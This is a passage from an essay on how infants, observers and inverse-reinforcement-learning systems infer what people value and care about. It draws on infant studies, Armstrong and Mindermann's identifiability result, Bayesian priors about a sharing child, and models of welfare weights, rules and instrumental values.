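Their third experiment fits this conclusion less well. The helper had to choose between a stranger and the character it had helped before, and infants showed no sign of expecting it to choose the latter. Pepe and colleagues suggest that the infants were curious which of the two the helper cared about more. To test this, they showed another group a helper that fetched a toy for each of three characters, A, B and C. It helped each three times, but chose B over A and C over B. When A and C then needed help together for the first time, infants looked longer if the helper chose A (8.7 seconds) than if it chose C (7.4 seconds).

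Pepe and colleagues take this to mean that infants had ranked the three by how much the helper cared about them. A simpler explanation is that the infants tracked how often each one was helped. C had received help every time it appeared, and A only half the time, so an infant who noticed this would expect C to get the toy even if she inferred nothing about how much the helper cared.

In *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026) found some evidence that infants between one and two years old do judge character. They showed the infants a film in which an aggressor chases and hits a victim until a protector moves between them. In another version, a bystander keeps out of the way instead, and in a control version the characters move at random. Afterwards, one of the characters divides four strawberries between two newcomers,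 either equally or three to one.

| Who shared the strawberries | Looking at equal shares | Looking at unequal shares | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | 10.7 s | 16.2 s | Yes |
| Victim | 9.5 s | 13.5 s | Yes |
| Character that had moved at random | 10.6 s | 14.0 s | No |
| Bystander | 9.9 s | 8.6 s | No |
| Aggressor | 13.4 s | 9.3 s | Yes |
| Protector, repeated | 9.1 s | 11.8 s | Yes |
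| Aggressor, repeated | 13.1 s | 12.0 s | No |

There were 32 infants in each of the first five groups and 48 in each of the last two. Infants seemed to expect the protector to share fairly. In the first experiment they also seemed to expect the aggressor to share unfairly, but this result did not replicate. The newcomers were strangers to everyone, so infants can't have based these expectations on anyone's fondness for the newcomers.

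Seeing the protector save the victim may have added nothing to what infants already expected, because infants of this age often expect equal shares from anyone. Those who had seen only random movement also leaned towards expecting equal shares, and they did not differ significantly from the protector group. There is better evidence that seeing the aggressor hit someone lowers infants' expectations of the aggressor, since the aggressor group did differ significantly from the random-movement group.

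Zeng and colleagues also asked parents about siblings and daycare. Infants with both siblings and daycare experience distinguished the protector from the aggressor, while infants with neither did not, and age made no difference. Zeng and colleagues think this supports theories that social experience drives moral development. But the analysis was exploratory, and experience could be sharpening an ability that infants already had.

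The two studies may not conflict. Pepe and colleagues suggest that fairness is better evidence of a general disposition than helping is, because a fair person avoids having favourites. They also think infants might infer kindness from someone who helped several characters impartially. But a single helpful act can't show any observer whether the helper is kind or just fond of the one being helped. If a kind stranger and a fond friend are equally likely to help the ball, seeing one of them help it doesn't change the odds between kindness and fondness. To tell them apart, an observer has to see how the helper treats someone else, just as we would learn more about Huck from how he treated a runaway he had never met.

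### Working back from behaviour to reward

Computer scientists face the same problem when they design an artificial system to work out what people want. One of their methods, inverse reinforcement learning, uses an agent's behaviour to estimate the reward function it seems to pursue, which gives each outcome a score. The observer already knows which actions the agent could have taken and what each would have led to. For each possible reward function, the method works out how an agent pursuing it would behave, then looks for a function for which this behaviour matches what the agent did.

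The earliest version of the method, from 2000, assumed that the agent always takes the best action. People don't, so later versions usually assume that they choose better actions more often than worse ones:

probability of an action = exp(β × value of that action) ÷ total of exp(β × value) for all available actions

Here β measures how reliably the agent picks what is best by its own standards. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost never makes a mistake. Suppose sharing a toy is worth 1 to a girl, keeping it is worth 0, and β is 1.4. The formula predicts that she will share about 80% of the time. An observer who sees her keep the toy once needn't conclude that she doesn't care about sharing.

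Several reward functions always fit the same behaviour. For example, doubling every score a reward function assigns doesn't change which action is best. This ambiguity is harmless, because a girl who prefers sharing to keeping does so under both functions. Watching her in more situations can remove some other ambiguities.

### Three agents who behave alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no amount of observation can remove. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to guess both the reward function and the planner.

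Three girls could share their toys in exactly the same situations yet differ in what they value. The rational girl values sharing and acts on that value. The perverse girl hates sharing but always does what is worst by her own standards. The indifferent girl values nothing and shares mechanically. In the formula above, the perverse girl has a negative β and the opposite values to the rational girl. The two minus signs cancel, so the formula gives both girls the same probabilities.

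The girls behave alike in every possible situation, so we can't tell them apart by putting them in new ones. Asking them what they want won't help either, because answering is also an action. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the two researchers, explains that if two theories make identical predictions, no observation can change their relative probability. That hardly matters in physics, where we can use either theory to predict what will happen, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to do one of the girls a favour, because a chance to share would please the rational girl and upset the perverse one.

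When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe both. By this measure, the perverse girl is about as simple as the rational one, since her description needs only two extra minus signs. The indifferent girl's description needs only a program that produces her behaviour and a reward of zero for everything. Any theory that predicts her behaviour already contains such a program, so no theory can be much simpler.

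They also argue that a realistic description of a person would be longer than any of these, because it has to include how her actions fall short of what she wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic description would have to include every such quirk and its size. The claim that a realistic description would be longer is a conjecture, while the rest of their argument follows mathematically if the programming language is reasonable. If both parts are right, a preference for simple theories would lead an observer away from the truth.

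Another simple theory is that the girl wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing. Locke's premise that actions are the best interpreters of thoughts leads to something like this if taken completely literally. The theory implies that nobody ever makes a mistake, so a man who drinks too much must want the hangover.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of David Hume's principle that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is a fact about that person, and it doesn't follow that they or anyone else ought to pursue it.

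They also give a more natural example, in which nobody is perverse. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and one unlikely pair of cards would let him win. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have inferred from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he will probably win. These aims are exact opposites for this hand, but either would explain her call.

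In Alice's case, other evidence would help. If we could see how she reasons, we might find that she was calculating from the cards and ignoring Bob's manner. We could also watch how she plays when she knows what Bob is holding. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who interprets these observations already assumes a great deal about how people pursue what they want.

### Assumptions that separate the three

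People often agree in their judgements of what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, such as beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. This resembles a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, but in an unusually strong form, because even unlimited evidence about behaviour would not be enough on its own to show what someone wants.

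An observer mainly has to assume that people want things and tend to act in ways that get them. This rules out someone who acts against her own wants and someone who wants nothing. A baby could learn part of this assumption from her own case, because she knows that she wants a rattle, reaches for it and usually gets it. To apply it to other people, she has to assume that their minds resemble hers, which their behaviour alone can't prove. She may be born with the assumption that they do, or she may only have a general tendency to expect similar things to work in similar ways.

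Observers also need to know what kinds of mistake people make. Locke and Leibniz drew different conclusions about parents who abandoned their infants to die, because they disagreed about how far custom can mislead people. Even if they had agreed on everything the parents did, they could still have disagreed about what the parents valued.

People probably learn much of what they believe about mistakes. Small children often hear "he didn't mean to", for example. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. This seems to conflict with their claim that the shared assumptions aren't learned from observation, unless they mean only a small core of them. A child does need a core of assumptions to learn the rest, since she can't learn from "he didn't mean to" until she has some idea of what the speaker is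 trying to tell her.

Finally, observers have beliefs about what people usually want. Mikhail thinks we assume people mean well unless something suggests otherwise. A child could learn this by observing the people around her, once she assumes that they act to get what they want. A moral nativist might say that she is born expecting people to care about each other. The results from infants who saw a character hit another and then share strawberries don't settle this, because the youngest infants had already lived among people for a year.

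A moral empiricist can therefore accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It gives a reason to think that people bring something unlearned to understanding others, but this could be a general assumption about how people pursue their aims. People need that assumption just as much to understand why someone is looking for her keys.

### A child who shares

An observer who has ruled out perverse and indifferent children must still choose between ordinary motives. Suppose she considers two possible motives for a boy at a nursery. If he cares about the other children, he shares his toys with probability 0.8, whether or not an adult is watching. If he wants approval, he shares with probability 0.8 when an adult is watching and 0.2 when he is alone with the other children.

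Both kinds of child share equally often in front of a teacher, so by Bayes's rule the observer's odds on which kind he is stay the same however many times she sees him do it. A caring child is four times as likely as the other kind to share when no adult is watching (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and 64 times as likely to share on three such occasions (4 × 4 × 4).

How confident the observer should then be depends on her prior.

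| Unwatched acts of sharing | Probability that he cares, from a prior of 0.5 | From a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 31% |
| 2 | 94% | 64% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% |

An observer's view of where moral discrimination comes from can affect her prior. One who agrees with Mencius that all children have the beginnings of compassion may start from 0.5 or higher, while one who thinks children share because adults have rewarded them for it may start from 0.1. After one unwatched act, the first observer will think the boy probably cares and the second will think he probably doesn't, although both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. More evidence brings them closer together, and after five unwatched acts even the second observer would be more than 99% sure that he cares.

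An observer can base her prior on how common a trait is rather than on a theory of its origins, since innate traits can be rare and learned ones almost universal. If she already knows how many children at this nursery share when no adult is looking, she can use that figure whether she thinks sharing is innate or learned. A theory of origins matters most when she has no such record, for example when she is judging people from a society she has never visited.

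The example also leaves out a third kind of child, one who shares out of habit. Heyes pointed out that animals keep up a rewarded habit long after the rewards stop. A boy whose father has often praised him for sharing might therefore go on sharing with probability 0.8 when he is alone, without caring about the other children or thinking about approval. An observer can't use unwatched sharing to tell him from a caring child. Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.1 for caring, 0.3 for habit and 0.6 for approval. Three unwatched acts reduce approval to about 2% and raise habit to 73% and caring to 24%, so habit is still three times as likely as caring.

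To tell whether a child shares out of care or habit, an observer needs a situation in which sharing would not help the other child. If a boy is crying because he wants his mother, a caring child might fetch a teacher, while a child with a habit of sharing might hand him a toy truck.

Multiplying by four for each act also assumes that the three acts are independent evidence, given the kind of child the boy is. If he shared with the same friend three times in one morning, he may simply have been in a good mood or fond of that friend. In the extreme case, the three acts count as one, and an observer who started at 50% should stop at 80%. Hartshorne and May found that honesty in one kind of test predicts honesty in another rather poorly, which is a reason to look for acts of different kinds. The observer must also be right that the boy believed he was unwatched.

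### Learning whose welfare counts

The observer of this boy has only a few possibilities to consider. Real people care about many others to different degrees. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a computer model of a learner who tries to work out these degrees from people's decisions. The learner assumes that people choose by adding up welfare in this way:

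utility = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × (total of α × welfare for each other person)

The number γ measures how much someone cares about other people in general, and a separate α for each person measures how much that person counts. Suppose γ is 0.5, and that giving Anna a turn on the swing would lower a girl's welfare by 2 units and raise Anna's by 5. If the girl's α for Anna is 0.6, the value of giving up her turn is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.6 × 5, or 0.5. If her α is only 0.2, the value is −0.5. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the same formula for imperfect choice as before, with β set to 5 in their simulations. The girl then gives up her turn 92% of the time if her α is 0.6 and 8% of the time if it is 0.2, so seeing her do it favours the higher α by about 12 to 1.

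This calculation works because β can't be negative in the model. If it could, the learner could explain the same choice by supposing that the girl has the opposite preferences and tends to choose what she likes less.

Nobody could learn a separate α for every pair of people they meet. The model therefore calculates each α from weights on a few kinds of relationship, such as kinship, shared group membership and exchanged favours. It adds a weight that applies to everyone and a term for special feelings about a particular person. A learner who sees that a man puts his relatives first can predict how he will treat a cousin she has never met. She also assumes that members of a group tend to give these relationships similar weights, so what she learns about one member helps her predict the others.

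In a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, learners mostly saw decisions by relatives and members of their own group. They quickly learned how those people weighed each other's welfare, but remained much less certain about the other group. The simulated people decided by the same formula that the learners assumed, which real people may not do. The simulation shows that a learner with the right assumptions could succeed, but not that children learn this way.

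Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that people are born able and inclined to give some weight to others' welfare, and that experience determines how much weight they give it in each kind of relationship. This is close to J. S. Mill's position after he conceded that care for others is part of human nature. They leave open whether children are born recognising relationships, such as those based on exchanging favours, or learn to.

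Their model separates the two explanations that Pepe and colleagues tested with infants. A helper may give a high weight to people in general, and so be kind to everyone, or may only have a special feeling for the ball. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that adults face the same ambiguity. Someone who cooperates with a few outsiders may be impartial, or may strongly favour his own group and happen to have a few friends outside it, and he may not know which is true of himself.

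On one account, Huck Finn's affection for Jim leads him to change his general weights, so he might come to value other black people as well. This is called "internal alignment", meaning that people adjust their principles to fit their attachments. But Huck's remark about the steamboat accident suggests that he may only have a special feeling for Jim. In that case, his general weights would still be much the same as those he learned in Missouri.

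### Rules that depend on the past

Sometimes the right thing to do depends on what happened earlier. Two girls may each be holding a toy that Anna wants, but only one promised hers to Anna yesterday. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) argues that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't represent an agent who follows rules that depend on the past. The method usually assumes that reward depends only on the current situation, the action and its immediate result. If the description of the current situation leaves out the promise, the method must predict that both girls will act alike.

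They illustrated this with a simulated robot that looks after a sick person and should give care only if the person's most recent signal was consent. At each step, the person had a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it, and otherwise gave no signal. The robot that demonstrated the correct behaviour remembered the last signal, but the learner's description of each step included only that step's signal, if there was one, and whether the robot had just given care. In each of 500 trials, the learner watched 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each and then acted on the reward function it had inferred. In every trial, it did the wrong thing at 30% to 70% of steps.

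Kasenberg and colleagues agree that adding the person's last signal to the description of the situation would work here. But they say that designers would have to know in advance which past events matter, and that knowing this is almost the same as knowing the rule. Recording every past event wouldn't help, because no situation would then occur twice and the learner could never generalise.

They are right about this difficulty, but reward functions as such don't cause it. An observer who remembers the promise can say that the first girl values keeping promises, and can score that like anything else. The learner in the simulation was almost certain to fail because it couldn't remember consent. The example does show that an observer must already have some idea of which facts could matter to the person she is watching. McDowell thought that outsiders to a moral outlook lack this idea, although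 he would have doubted that anyone could give them a list of those facts.

Kasenberg and colleagues prefer to infer rules directly. Their method looks for a short rule that the observed agent breaks much less often than an agent acting at random would. It can find rules that depend on earlier events, such as "after consent, give care until the person withdraws consent". But it also needs somebody to supply the basic facts, such as consent, from which it builds the rules.

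They suggest that inferring rules from behaviour might work well enough even for an agent that follows no rules and only pursues rewards. This is useful for prediction, but it means that finding a rule doesn't show that the agent has it in mind. Quine made the same objection to the idea that speakers follow the rules linguists write down.

### Inferring values from other values

Even a long record of someone's conduct leaves out most of what they value. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never found one there, so he has never shown this preference by running away. Yet we can be confident that he has it, and equally confident that a stranger does too.

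De Font-Reaulx thinks we can infer some of people's values from others, because people value most things as a means to something else. For example, we know that people value their health and that a scorpion threatens it, so we can infer that they would want to avoid one. He proposes that artificial systems should learn to infer values in this way as well as from behaviour.

His own illustration is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccine. A method that looked only at her behaviour might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In fact she wants to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine will help. He calculates the value of an outcome like this:

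value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the difference it makes to other things the person values

Suppose Miriam counts having the flu as −100 and not having it as 0. She believes the vaccine would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, it is worth 0.06 × 100, or 6, to her. If she came to believe the vaccine didn't work, it would be worth nothing to her, although she would dislike the flu as much as before. An observer who knows her reason can predict that she would then stop getting vaccinated, but one who thinks she values vaccination for its own sake can't.

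This helps with Huck's kind of case too, because it separates what people care about from what they believe will protect it. But the observer still has to know why a person acts. Miriam might get the vaccine because her employer requires it or because she wants to protect her elderly father. De Font-Reaulx proposes combining the behaviour with what the observer already knows about the person's beliefs and values, which again makes the conclusion depend on a prior. His example of the stranger and the scorpion is also weaker support than he suggests, because we might assume that strangers dislike whatever we dislike, without working out what a scorpion would do to their health.

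His proposal is more useful for values that serve other values than for finding out what someone values in the first place. The boy at the nursery may share because it makes Anna happy. The observer can then ask why he wants her to be happy. If he wants it only because the teacher praises him when other children are happy, he should lose interest in Anna's happiness when the teacher blames him for it. If he cares about Anna for her own sake, he should mind the blame but still be glad that she is happy.
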